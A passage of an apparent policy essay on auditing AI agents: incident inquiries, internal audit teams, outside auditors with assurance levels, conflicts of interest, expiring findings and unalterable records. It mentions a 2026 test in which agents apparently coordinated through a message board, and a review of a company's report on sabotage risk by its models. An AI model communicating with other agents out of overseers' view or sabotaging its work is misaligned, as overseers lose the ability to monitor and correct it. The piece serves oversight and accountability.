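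A blame-free inquiry would be excessive for a wrongly refunded sofa. The retailer and its supplier can settle the $1,800 under their contract and correct the policy search. The case for such an inquiry is much stronger after a serious incident. In June 2026 OpenAI's responders correctly worked out that agents were using a message board, and the test went on. Finding out why it continued requires candid answers from the people on call, who may be less candid if a prosecutor or a claimant's lawyer will read what they say. But aviation's protection keeps some useful findings from people who are owed compensation. They can still gather their own evidence, but that would be hard if the only logs were on the developer's computers.

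### Auditors inside the company

An internal auditor could read the logs without waiting for an incident or a court order. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that examines a company's controls and reports directly to its board. Banks and listed companies have had such teams for decades. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should make someone responsible for providing assurance about their risk management, but they can choose who.

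Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit. At the model level, auditors might test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. At the system level, they check the surrounding software and procedures, including whether logs capture the relevant interactions, whether monitoring produces alerts people can act on, and whether staff can contain an incident. At the governance level, they look at who may release a model and who can stop it.

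The audit of systems is the most relevant to an agent's records, and it should be one of the more practical because auditors can use familiar methods from computer security. It can also find problems that an audit of governance could miss. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit agency that had a huge data breach in 2017. The company had documented its risks and its incident procedures but had not fixed a known flaw. Similarly, an auditor who read only OpenAI's incident procedures in June 2026 might have approved them, but would have learned much more by asking what the responders had done about the message board.

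Companies commonly audit high-risk areas once a year, but agents and their models change faster than that. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping annual audits for slow-changing matters such as decision rights, and adding quick six-to-eight-week reviews after a surprise. They also recommend continuous automated checks. These checks matter more when logs are deleted between audits. If a company keeps its logs for only six months, an auditor who arrives once a year can't examine the first half of that year.

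The obvious objection is that the company is checking itself. A developer could set up an audit team, mention it in every safety report and ignore what it finds, so that the team only makes the company look safe. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may see in-house work as "marking one's own homework". Reporting to the board gives the auditors some protection from managers, but the board may want the next model released as much as the managers do. Auditors drawn from the safety team could also have to review controls they had recently designed.

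They prefer to keep a chief audit executive inside the company and bring in outside specialists for particular audits. This lets the company restrict its most sensitive material to its own staff, but it also limits what outsiders can check, as one of their examples shows. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers about a list of assumptions and did not itself inspect most of the sensitive evidence. A reviewer working this way can find weak arguments but will have trouble detecting false claims.

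### Auditors from outside

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call for outside auditors to have much deeper access, including to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. They argue that publishing more information wouldn't be enough, because many safety details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They also cite the poor record of self-checking in other industries.

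They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell a reader how far to trust an audit's conclusions:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's own statements, and a wider look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
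- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out deception by the company on any matter of real significance.

The levels would address a weakness of SOC 2 reports, which can look equally authoritative whether the accountant tested the logs thoroughly or took the client's word. The levels would also give customers a reason to ask for better evidence. But labelling an audit doesn't improve it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier AI auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They suggest a supervisory body for auditors, modelled on the one that oversees audits of US public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

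Payment can also create conflicts of interest. In Illinois the developer will choose and pay its auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. Those rules prevent the crudest conflicts, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be agreeable. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms, and research into other ways to pay. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they could benefit from the demand for audits it would create. The amount of auditing they recommend therefore deserves scrutiny, although most of their safeguards would make auditors' work harder.

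The paper also proposes that audit findings expire, because a change to the model, its instructions or the surrounding software can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Illinois, by comparison, requires a new audit only once a year. Under the proposal, each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically when one of them failed. For the refund agent, the finding that "the agent refuses late refunds" might depend on a particular model version and set of instructions. If the supplier replaced the model, the retailer would know at once that the finding no longer applied.

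An outside auditor has more credibility than an internal team but knows less about the agents. Someone who worked with OpenAI's agents every day might have realised sooner than METR did that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name. But an internal team could find a problem and have nobody outside the company to tell. The two could check each other if the outside auditor compared the internal team's findings with a sample of the original logs and asked what the company had done about each finding.

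Even then, both would depend on the company's records. An auditor at AAL-1 may have to assume that the log is complete. An auditor who claimed to rule out deception would have to prove that it is, and Zhao's two refund histories show that nobody can do that from the log alone. The auditor would also need a record that the audited company couldn't alter, such as the payment company's list of refunds or the model provider's copy of the requests. The law would have to ensure that those records still existed when the auditor asked for them.
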